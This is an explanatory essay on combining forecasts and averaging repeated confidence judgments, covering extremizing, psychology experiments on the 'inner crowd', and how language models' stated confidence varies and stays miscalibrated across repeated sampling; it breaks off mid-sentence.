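Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extends the theorem from yes-or-no events to any numerical outcome and explains why averaging causes underconfidence. Suppose two analysts forecast a company's sales. Both have read a market report that adds 10,000 units to their forecasts. One also has private information worth another 6,000 units, and the other has different private information worth 4,000. Their forecasts are 16,000 and 14,000 above the usual level, and the average is 15,000. If the three pieces of information are independent and their effects add up, the best forecast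 is 20,000 above the usual level. The average is lower because it counts the shared report in full but each private piece at only half its value.

The median has the same weakness. Satopää proves that, when forecasters have finite amounts of information, no rule uses all the information in their forecasts if its result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree. Averages work best when forecasters share nearly all their information. For example, in 1906, 787 visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox they could all see. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

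### What averaging does to an overconfident model

The algebra of the proof leads to two results about repeated confidence estimates for one fixed proposition, such as "this answer is right". They are plain arithmetic from the definitions and not findings from a published experiment. One, which the two rounds of fixed-answer re-asking already illustrated, is that averaging leaves mean overconfidence unchanged:

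$$E[\bar{c} - y] = E[c - y]$$

A model that is 20 points too confident in single replies is still 20 points too confident after a thousand.

The other result concerns E[*c*(*c* − *y*)], which is the gap between confidence and outcome, weighted by confidence. It is zero for a calibrated model, as the proof showed. Averaging doesn't affect E[*cy*], but it cuts the noise variance within each question from *σ<sub>u</sub>*² to *σ<sub>u</sub>*²/*n*, and E[*c*²] falls by the difference. So

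$$E[\bar{c}(\bar{c}-y)] = E[c(c-y)] - \sigma_u^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Averaging always lowers the weighted gap and the expected Brier score by the same amount. Whether this improves calibration depends on what the gap was before averaging.

| Single samples | Noise (standard deviation) | Weighted gap, one sample | Weighted gap, very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judgment plus noise | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
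| Calibrated as stated | 0.10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Mean confidence 0.90, accuracy 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.18 |

In the top row, averaging removes the entire error. In the middle row, it causes underconfidence.

The bottom row describes a model whose confidence centres on 90% for every question, with noise unrelated to whether the answer is right. Here E[*c*²] is 0.81 + 0.0025 and E[*cy*] is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, so the weighted gap is 0.1825. Averaging can remove at most 0.0025 of this gap, however many samples are averaged. The remaining 0.18 is the mean confidence (0.90) times the mean overconfidence (0.20). More noise wouldn't help, because it would increase a single sample's weighted gap by exactly as much as averaging could later remove.

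Averaging has nevertheless improved the calibration of overconfident human experts. Hora (2004) studied experts who give a whole probability distribution for an unknown quantity. Hora proved that a linear combination of well-calibrated distributions can only make calibration worse. However, Hora also used an example and data from a large risk study to show that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts' distributions can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that.

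An overconfident expert's distribution is too narrow. If one expert expects a bridge to cost between 90 and 110 million dollars and another expects 120 to 140 million, the average of their distributions covers both ranges. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) make the general point in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging tends to widen distributions, which helps explain why it works well when the individual ones are too narrow.

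The same thing can happen with the probability of an event. Suppose each of the two forecasters with separate 80% clues overrates the clue and states 94% or 6% instead of 80% or 20%. Each is then overconfident by 14 points. When they agree on 94%, the average is also 94%, which is what two agreeing clues justify. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is also correct, so averaging has completely cured their overconfidence. If both had relied on the same clue, the average would still be 94%, but the event would happen only 80% of the time. Adding a third overconfident forecaster with a separate clue would make the average underconfident, because it would stay at 94% when all three agreed, while three agreeing clues justify 98%.

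Hora's result therefore transfers poorly to repeated samples from one model. The experts' errors offset each other because the experts disagreed. When a model overrates the same clue in every sample, its estimates disagree very little, so averaging them offsets little of the error.

### Extremizing

If an average is too timid, the obvious correction is to push it outwards. Forecasting researchers call this extremizing: moving an average probability away from 0.5, towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. A common formula raises the odds, *c̄*/(1 − *c̄*), to a power *a*, which gives the new probability

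$$c^{*} = \frac{\bar{c}^{\,a}}{\bar{c}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{c})^{a}}$$

With *a* = 1, the average stays the same. With *a* = 2, an average of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (odds of 16 to 1), which is the correct probability for two separate 80% clues.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons for moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. First, probabilities can't go beyond those limits, so noise in estimates near either one pulls their average towards the middle. For example, a judgment of 98% came out as an average of 95%. The median would still be 98%, although it doesn't correct an error that the estimates share. Second, each forecaster allows for their own ignorance. Someone who knows only one clue is right to say 80%, but the group as a whole knows more than any of its members, so its forecast should be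 more extreme. This problem affects the median as much as the mean.

Extremizing, or pushing the average forecast away from 0.5, has worked for large groups of people. The Good Judgment Project collected thousands of forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. These questions required specialised knowledge, which probably varied widely between forecasters. According to Satopää, the average forecast was underconfident, and extremizing it significantly reduced its squared error.

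How far to extremize an average depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model the information about an event as a pool of small pieces of evidence for and against it. The event happens if the evidence in favour outweighs the evidence against, and each forecaster sees only part of the pool. If two forecasters see the same tenth of the pool and both say 80%, the right combined forecast is 80%. If they see two separate tenths, the model's formula gives 96%. Forecasts based on identical information need no extremizing, and they need more as the overlap shrinks. The researchers also show that when forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm, but they stress that improvement is not guaranteed.

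Raising the odds of an averaged forecast to a power above 1 makes the forecast overconfident when the estimates share their evidence. For example, if two forecasts of 80% rest on the same clue and 80% is correct, an exponent of 2 raises the average to about 94%.

Extremizing can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* defines extremizing as a move away from the prior probability, which need not be 50%. Suppose an event's prior probability is 5% and two forecasters have separate clues that each raise it to 20%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the probability to 54%. A rule that pushes 20% away from 50% with an exponent of 2 would lower it to 6%.

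Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, found that the best way to combine forecasts doesn't always make the average more extreme. They also consider "anti-extremizing", which makes it less extreme. Their methods were more accurate than existing ones on two public datasets. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that someone has to choose the exponent, and the value that worked best on one collection of questions may not suit another.

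For the model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time, an exponent of 2 would raise the average to 99% and increase its overconfidence from 20 points to 29. Lowering the average to 70% takes an exponent of about 0.39, which amounts to recalibration.

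## What happens when one person's repeated judgments are averaged

Psychologists have mostly studied repeated judgments of quantities, where the effect of averaging is easy to see. Suppose someone guesses 45 and the right answer is 50. Averaging in a second guess brings the estimate closer to 50 only if the second guess is between 45 and 65, as Gaertig and Simmons (2021) point out in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*. The second guess must move in the right direction, but it can overshoot the answer by up to three times the original error.

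Whether the average of a person's two guesses beats the first depends on where the second guess comes from. Gaertig and Simmons imagine Sally, who has to estimate what percentage of people prefer psychology to economics, and whose guesses vary at random around the right answer. If her second guess is drawn at random from the same spread as her first, the average beats the first guess with a probability of 0.64, because after a guess that is too high, the next tends to be lower. If she instead starts from her first guess and moves up or down at random, the probability drops to 0.44, because she moves the right way only half the time and sometimes goes too far.

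### Asking the same person twice

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group unexpectedly got the same questions again straight away and had to give different answers. Another group answered them again three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, after registering their method and planned analysis. The table gives the mean squared errors from both experiments, in squared percentage points.

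| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, straight away | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, straight away | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the average was slightly more accurate than either single guess. When people answered again straight away, the average's squared error was about 8% lower than the first guess's in both experiments. For the Leuven students, this reduced the typical error from 24 percentage points to 23. Two other attempts to repeat the immediate version found smaller gains of about 4% and 2%, and the second was not statistically significant. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess gives about a tenth of the gain from asking a second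 person, and that waiting three weeks raises this to about a third.

The two experiments seem to disagree about the benefit of waiting. In the original data, the gain over the first guess was 47 without a delay and 95 with one. In Leuven it was 48 and 50. The Brier identity, which also holds for guesses of a quantity, helps to explain the difference. Under this identity, averaging reduces the mean squared error of the two guesses by exactly their variance. For the Leuven students, this reduction was 61 when they answered straight away and 86 after three weeks, so the delay did go with more varied guesses, as in the original experiment.

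But the Leuven students' second guesses were also worse than their first, by 26 when made immediately and by 72 after three weeks. Subtracting half of that difference from the gain over the first guess leaves gains of 48 and 50. Waiting therefore made the second guess more independent but also less accurate. The comparison is rough because Steegen and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, and the groups' first guesses already differed in accuracy.

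Both experiments also told people to give a second answer that differed from their first, and some of the variation may come from that instruction.

### The ceiling in three casino competitions

In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed all 1.2 million guesses from a competition that Holland Casino, a Dutch chain, ran at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed the number of objects in a plastic container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guess won €100,000 or a share of it. About 60,000 players a year made more than one guess.

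A few enormous guesses pulled the plain mean to between 4 and 10 times the true number, so the researchers averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean. On the log scale, the average of a player's first two guesses had a squared error 21%, 19% and 14% lower than the first guess alone in the three years. Averaging accounted for only part of the reduction, because second guesses were more accurate than first ones. Players could think the problem over and talk to one another between attempts.

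To separate the effect of averaging from that of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem also combined each player's guesses in random order. Five guesses from one player were then worth between 1.34 and 1.41 guesses from different players, and an unlimited number would be worth between 1.46 and 1.57. The error that stayed with a player from guess to guess had about twice the variance of the random noise, so the error correlation, measured around the crowd's average guess, was about two thirds. At that correlation, the effective-sample-size formula gives 1.36 for five guesses, which is within the observed range. Rauhut and Lorenz's ceiling of 1.28 people came from a laboratory experiment with far fewer participants, so the two results support each other.

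Averaging across players removes their individual errors but not the errors they share. The geometric mean of all the guesses was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. In 2015 it was no better than a typical single guess.

In all three competitions, averaging a player's guesses helped more when more time separated them. The correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when the player entered them together to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Averaging reduced error by 16–18% relative to a typical single guess in the first case and by about 30% in the second. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even with typical gaps of more than six days, averaging unlimited guesses from one player was worth at most as much as averaging single guesses from 1.75 people, after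 the researchers removed the effect of learning. Averaging five guesses made within half a day worked about as well as averaging two made more than six days apart, or better.

One early experiment had no such ceiling. In the 1930s, the psychologist J. Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, some of them as many as 50 times. Averaging one person's rankings improved them as much as averaging rankings from different people. According to Herzog and Hertwig, in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, this worked because people couldn't recognise the weights and so couldn't remember their earlier rankings. But language models make correlated errors even in fresh sessions, so forgetting doesn't always make errors independent.

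### Telling people to assume they were wrong

Researchers can also ask people to think differently the second time, instead of waiting for them to forget their first estimate. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed this in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* and called it "dialectical bootstrapping". In this method, people assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons imply it was too high or too low, and then make a new estimate from this perspective. This is a version of the "consider the opposite" technique, which psychologists had already used to reduce bias in judgment.

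MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009) describes the experiment, in which 101 students at the University of Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events. The British Psychological Society reports that for students who followed the instruction, averaging improved accuracy by 4.1% over their first estimates, and 72% of them benefited. Students who simply estimated twice gained 0.3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

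Critics objected that the instruction mainly stops people from repeating their first answer, and that its advantage disappears with accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended the method in a reply. The objection is about why the instruction works as much as whether it does. Averaging gains nothing when a person repeats the first answer exactly, so any instruction that prevents repetition could help.

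The third step, deciding whether the first estimate was too high or too low, can backfire. In nine experiments with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons had people guess things such as the percentage of survey respondents who were more interested in politics than in sports. Before guessing again, half of the participants had to state whether their first guess was too high or too low. This made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first, such as 80% after 70%. On most questions the correct answer was not extreme, and the gain from averaging shrank, sometimes disappearing or turning into a loss. The gain increased on the few questions with extreme correct answers, such as the 16% who preferred Indian food to Mexican food.

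The question was a more explicit version of Herzog and Hertwig's third step, which people only had to think about. But the result matters for any instruction to vary repeated judgments, because a different second guess doesn't necessarily have an independent error. If the instruction leads people to shift every second guess in the same direction, it adds a new bias that averaging the two guesses only halves.

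### When a second guess adds nothing

*Repeated judgment sampling* (Müller-Trede, 2011) tested whether the benefit of averaging depends on the type of question. Students in Barcelona answered 60 questions twice, with the consider-the-opposite instruction before the second round. Twenty questions asked for the year of an event, twenty for a percentage, and twenty for some other number, such as the average depth of the Mediterranean or the distance from Barcelona to Hamburg. On years and percentages, averaging a student's two answers gave between a quarter and a third of the gain from averaging one student's answer with another's.

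On the general numerical questions, averaging two answers from the same student brought no detectable gain. The average error, measured as a difference in natural logarithms, was 1.8, which corresponds to a factor of six. Averaging a student's two answers reduced this error by 0.01, while averaging one student's answer with another's reduced it by 0.24.

This can happen partly because Müller-Trede measured absolute error. When two guesses are both too low, the absolute error of their average equals the average of their absolute errors, so averaging gains nothing. Averaging helps only when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, and someone who puts a distance at a sixth of its real value is likely to guess too low the second time as well.

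Müller-Trede suspected that averaging had not reliably helped because the answers had no natural limits, since a percentage must lie between 0 and 100 but a distance can be almost anything. Giving students a range that contained the answer reduced their average error from 1.8 to 0.5, but averaging still produced no reliable gain. The analysis covered only 74 students, so it could have missed a small effect. Rauhut and Lorenz had found gains from averaging two guesses on four of their six questions.

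Practice can also remove the benefit. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people between 50 and 100 stars on a screen for two seconds and asked how many there were. They used six different numbers of stars and showed each number ten times, in a new arrangement each time. A second group did the same task after 12 practice trials that gave the right answer. Fiechter and Kornell split the squared error, as a proportion of the true number, into a part averaging can remove and a part it can't.

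| Squared proportional error | Removable by averaging | Not removable |
|---|---|---|
| One person, without practice | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| One person, after practice | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Different people, without practice | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| Different people, after practice | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Practice cut the squared error of people's first guesses to about a fifth. It also reduced the error that averaging one person's guesses could remove to almost nothing, and the statistical evidence favoured a value of zero. People now gave nearly the same answer every time, and that answer was still typically wrong by about 14%. Averaging different people's guesses still helped because their remaining errors differed. Consistent answers are therefore a poor sign of accuracy, even from someone who has become much better at a task.

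People also tend not to average when they have the chance. Müller-Trede showed students their two earlier answers and offered money for an accurate third one. Only a small minority averaged consistently, and more than 30% of the third answers fell outside the range of the first two. The third answers were not significantly more accurate than the first. For questions about years and percentages, averaging the first two answers would have been more accurate than using the third.

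### Repeated confidence judgments

There is much less evidence on averaging one person's confidence, the closest human parallel to averaging a model's verbalized confidence. In two studies, Ariely and colleagues compared averaging one person's repeated judgments with averaging across people, and concluded that as few as two to six judges can bring a substantial improvement. Herzog and Hertwig later wrote in a review that the within-person averaging had no benefit, while Litvinova and colleagues, a group that includes Herzog and Hertwig, wrote that it had a benefit, though a small one compared with that of averaging across people.

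Litvinova and colleagues then analysed part of the same data again, together with two other datasets:

- **City populations (Ariely and colleagues).** 64 students at the University of North Carolina judged statements about which of two American cities was larger, giving a probability from 0 to 100%. They saw the statements one at a time or in opposite pairs, and judged them again later in the same session.
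- **Shapes and lines.** 50 students at the University of Haifa chose the larger of two shapes or the longer of two lines and gave a confidence from 50 to 100%. They did it again a week later. The psychologist Asher Koriat had published these data in 2012.
- **General knowledge.** 256 Americans answered 25 questions online, such as whether Sofia is the capital of Romania or Bulgaria, and gave a confidence from 50 to 100%. Litvinova and colleagues collected these data themselves and had everyone answer twice in one session.

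The median correlation between a person's first and second confidence judgments ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 across the datasets. These are correlations between the judgments themselves, not between their errors, so they don't show how much averaging can help.

Litvinova and colleagues compared averaging the judgments with "maximizing", which keeps the answer given with higher confidence, along with that confidence. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score relative to people's first judgments, measured in Cohen's *d*, here the mean improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements across people. A negative number means the score got worse.

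| Task | Averaging | Taking the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| City populations, opposite pairs | 1.00 | −0.57 |
| City populations, single statements | 1.32 | −0.56 |
| Shapes | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Lines | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| General knowledge, simple repeat | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| General knowledge, consider the opposite | 0.49 | −0.22 |

Averaging helped in all six cases, and taking the higher figure helped in none. But *d* measures how consistently people benefited, not how much. If averaging improved nearly everyone's Brier score by 0.002, *d* would be large even though the improvement was tiny. The Brier identity also makes a consistent benefit almost inevitable here, because people's two rounds were mostly about equally good. A small benefit shared by most people would fit both the values of *d* for the city data and Litvinova and colleagues' description of the original result, but not the review's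 statement that there was no benefit.

In the general-knowledge experiment, 119 participants saw their first answer and confidence again. In a version of the consider-the-opposite instruction, they were asked to assume that both were inaccurate, think of reasons why, and give a new answer and confidence. The other 137 answered as if they had never seen the questions. The median correlation between the two rounds was 0.77 with the instruction and 0.85 without it.

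This lower correlation came with a somewhat larger gain from averaging. The difference in gain between the groups had a *d* of 0.28 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.59), so the evidence for a real advantage is suggestive at best. The instruction also had to counteract the effect of showing people their earlier answers, which would normally make a second judgment more like the first.

### Kind and wicked questions

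Taking the higher figure did harm because some questions mislead most people. Psychologists call a question "kind" if most people answer it correctly and "wicked" if most get it wrong. Litvinova and colleagues' example of a wicked question is whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia. Many Europeans would say Sydney, because it is better known.

According to Koriat, people's confidence depends on how consistently the clues that come to mind favour one answer. Since people tend to share the same clues, confidence follows the majority opinion rather than the truth. The three datasets fit this account. On kind questions, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This reversed on wicked questions, and the reversal grew stronger as the majority for the wrong answer grew.

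Litvinova and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied the difficulty of the questions and the similarity of the two judgments separately. For each question, the simulation drew two values representing the evidence a person had on two occasions, and converted each into one of 11 confidence levels from 0 to 100%. The chance of a correct answer ranged from 10% to 90%, and the correlation between the two values from 0 to 0.75. Averaging the two confidence levels improved the Brier score in all 36 combinations, by at most about 0.03, and the improvement shrank as the correlation rose. Using the higher confidence level instead improved the score by 0.065 when people were right 90% of the time and the judgments were uncorrelated, but worsened it by 0.09 when they were right 20% of the time. It beat averaging only when people were right more than about 60% of the time.

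A short calculation explains the difference. Let *P* be the chance that the more confident answer is right. The expected Brier score of a stated probability depends on its squared distance from *P*, so the better of two figures is the one closer to *P*. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Bulgaria at first and later 70% confident in Romania. With only two possible answers, 70% for Romania means 30% for Bulgaria, and the average is 60% for Bulgaria. Keeping the 90% is therefore better only if *P* is above 75%, the midpoint between 60% and 90%. In general, with *C<sub>H</sub>* for the higher confidence and *C<sub>L</sub>* for the lower one, averaging is better when

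$$P < \frac{3C_H + 1 - C_L}{4} \quad \text{if the answers differ, or} \quad P < \frac{3C_H + C_L}{4} \quad \text{if they agree.}$$

Both limits are above one half, so averaging always beats taking the higher figure on a wicked question, where *P* is below one half. When the answers differ, the first limit can't exceed 7/8, so taking the higher figure is always better if the more confident answer is at least that likely to be right. People are bad at telling kind questions from wicked ones in advance, so Litvinova and colleagues recommend averaging as the default.

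Averaging doesn't remove the error on wicked questions. If someone is 90% confident that Sydney is Australia's capital and later 80% confident, the average is 85%. Its squared error is 0.7225, barely better than the mean of 0.725 for the two separate judgments, because both favor the same wrong answer.

Averaging can make discrimination worse. In the simulation, it strengthened the link between confidence and correctness on kind questions. On wicked questions, where higher confidence went with wrong answers, it strengthened that reversed link, which noise in the single judgments had partly hidden. The Brier score still improved, because averaging reduced other parts of the error by more than the loss in discrimination added.

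Extremizing carries a similar risk. Litvinova and colleagues expect it to help more on kinder questions and do more harm on more wicked ones. They also expect an average of one person's judgments to need less extremizing than an average across people, because one person's judgments draw on more of the same information.

### Why averaging made people less overconfident

Litvinova and colleagues split the Brier scores into components and found that averaging improved the scores mainly by reducing bias, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The earlier result that averaging leaves mean overconfidence unchanged does not rule this out, because it assumes that every estimate refers to the same fixed answer, and people in these experiments could change their answers.

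The Bulgaria and Romania example shows how averaging can reduce overconfidence when a person changes their answer. The two judgments have a mean confidence of 80%, but exactly one is right, so their accuracy is 50% and they are overconfident by 30 points. Averaging them gives a single answer, Bulgaria, with 60% confidence. If the more confident answer is right half the time on questions like this, the overconfidence falls to 10 points.

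In general, averaging two conflicting judgments lowers overconfidence by

$$P - (1 - C_L)$$

With *P* = 0.5 and *C<sub>L</sub>* = 0.7, that is the 20 points in the example. If people changed their answer on 15% of the questions, and all of those questions were like this one, averaging would lower their overall overconfidence by 3 points. Questions where they kept their answer would contribute nothing. On a wicked enough question, where *P* is below 0.3 in this example, averaging would increase overconfidence instead.

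This explanation is inferred from how Litvinova and colleagues combined conflicting answers, and their main text doesn't test it. People may instead have been less confident in the second round, which would make the average less overconfident than the first judgment. But the researchers found few systematic differences between the rounds, so this probably isn't the main reason.

If the reconstruction is right, averaging a language model's repeated confidence estimates can bring the same benefit only when the model answers the question from scratch each time, and only on questions where its answer changes. The benefit is also harder to obtain when a question has more than two possible answers. In the time-zone example, 80% confidence in Russia limits France's probability to at most 20% but doesn't determine its exact value.

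## What varies when a language model is asked again

Two replies to the same question can differ for several reasons, and the way someone repeats the question determines which of them apply.

One reason is the random choice of words. A model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text and then draws one. Suppose that when a model reaches its confidence figure, it gives "95" a probability of 60%, "90" a probability of 30% and "85" a probability of 10%. Repeated draws will produce all three. The temperature setting, *T*, sharpens or flattens these probabilities by turning each *p<sub>i</sub>* into

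$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the probability of "95" rises to 78%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model writes "95" every time. Users can't always choose the temperature. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and could run one, OpenAI's o3, only at a temperature of 1.

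A random choice early in a reply can also change the reasoning that follows. On the time-zone question, a model will probably answer France if it starts with overseas territories and Russia if it starts with the width of each country. The new reasoning may change the answer or only the model's confidence in it.

Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order a server uses can depend on how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the replies then diverge. The company that runs the model can also replace it. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) warn in *CFOs Meet LLMs* that the version behind the name "gpt-5.4" can change without notice.

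The table shows which sources of variation each of the three procedures lets in.

| Source of variation | Full re-answering | Fixed-answer re-asking | Several estimates in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes | Yes | Yes, but each figure follows the earlier ones |
| Different reasoning | Yes | Only about the rating, if the prompt allows reasoning | Little, since the figures share one reply |
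| Different answer | Yes | No | No, if all figures concern one claim |
| Different wording | Only if someone changes the prompt | Only if someone changes the prompt | No |
| Unrepeatable computation | Yes | Yes | Affects the reply as a whole |

### What the average is an average of

If the model writes its figure without reasoning first, the average of many repeats approaches the mean of the possible figures, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. In the example, that is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 85, or 92.5%. At a temperature of 0.5 the average would approach 93.8%, and at zero it would be 95%. The average therefore depends partly on the temperature, which has nothing to do with the question, and none of the three values is necessarily right.

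In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé estimate the mean of a model's repeated confidence scores from a single reply. They take the model's probabilities for each possible tens digit and units digit and calculate the expected value, treating the two digits as independent. Where a service reveals these probabilities, regenerating only the score at the end of the reply mostly re-estimates a mean that can already be calculated from them.

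Full re-answering also averages over different reasoning and different answers, and the stated figures can understate how much the replies disagree. The five time-zone figures (90, 95, 80, 85 and 90) have a standard deviation of 5 points. But the 80% was for Russia, which leaves at most 20% for France. Replacing the 80 with 20 raises the standard deviation to 28 points.

This happens because stated confidence changes little when the answer changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had 11 models answer factual questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Among answers with the same meaning, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 2 points or less. When the meaning changed, confidence shifted by only 3 to 8 points beyond that variation, depending on the set of questions. The shift was similar whether or not the change affected correctness, averaging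 8.9 points when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 8.4 points otherwise.

Some individual cases are more extreme than these averages. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model gave 100% confidence to the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% to the right answer, "concave".

### How confident models are in a single reply

Any bias in a model's single replies will reappear in every sample. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

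One experiment varied difficulty without changing the type of question. The models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the person's age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when the true figure was 92.0%.

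People show the same "hard-easy effect", which Michael and colleagues attribute partly to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Averaging doesn't change mean overconfidence while the guesses stay the same, even though the noise explanation might suggest that it would help. The models would therefore still be about 25 points too confident on the hardest version of the task.

The bias also differs between models. Five models marketed for reasoning had a mean confidence of 53.5% on the lifespan task and an accuracy of 54.2%, so they had almost no overall bias. Six ordinary chat models had a mean confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%. One of them, Claude Haiku 3, had a mean confidence of about 80%, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

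ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each at a temperature of 1. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the models couldn't know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table gives results for four of the models and one human volunteer, with the standard deviation of the Brier score across the three runs.

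| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Overconfidence is common but not universal, so lowering every model's stated confidence by the same amount would make some models' calibration worse.

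Asking a model again about a fixed answer can itself bias its confidence estimate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as coming from the user. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

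Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, but the test made that result likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any general drop in confidence would have improved calibration. The size of the improvement may differ for answers that a model chose itself, which are right more often. The shift in confidence still matters for averaging, because presenting the answer in the same way every time shifts every estimate equally, and averaging does not remove that shift.

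The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* falls between the two versions because it presents the answer as the model's own but includes it in a new request.

### A few round numbers

Models use very little of the scale from 0 to 100 when they state their confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

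Random sampling doesn't stop models from rounding to multiples of five. At a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's figures on the general-knowledge questions were multiples of five. An unusual scale didn't stop the rounding either. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's figures were multiples of five, compared with the 20% an even spread would give. Some reasoning models round much less. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan task, multiples of five made up 91% of the chat models' figures but only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which is close to chance.

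Averaging can recover a value between two round numbers only if the model sometimes writes each of them. For example, a model that writes "95" in 60% of replies and "90" in the rest averages 93%. If it writes "95" every time, the average is 95% even if 93% would have been right, because every reply has the same rounding error.

Averages look less rounded than single estimates. On four text-classification tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen3-32B's single confidence estimates. The share fell to 45% when they averaged four samples. Part of the added detail comes from the arithmetic, since four estimates of 90 or 95 can average 91.25, 92.5 or 93.75.

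### How much do identical calls differ?

In one of the larger tests of repeatability, Graham, Harvey and Jha had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate that person's optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They made three identical calls for each of 6,075 real survey responses. The three scores had a mean standard deviation of 2.2 points, and about 96% of the total variance lay between survey responses rather than between repeated calls.

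These are optimism scores, not verbalized confidence, and the prompts may have made them unusually stable. Where possible, the prompts included the CFO's earlier answers and the model's earlier forecasts for the same CFO, with instructions to take both into account. But the model could also search the web, which might have made the scores vary more between calls.

It is tempting to use 0.96 as the error correlation, *r*, in the formula for effective sample size. But it is a raw correlation between scores, which reflects real differences between CFOs as well as shared error. If *q<sub>j</sub>* now stands for the answer that the model should have given on survey response *j*, the two quantities are

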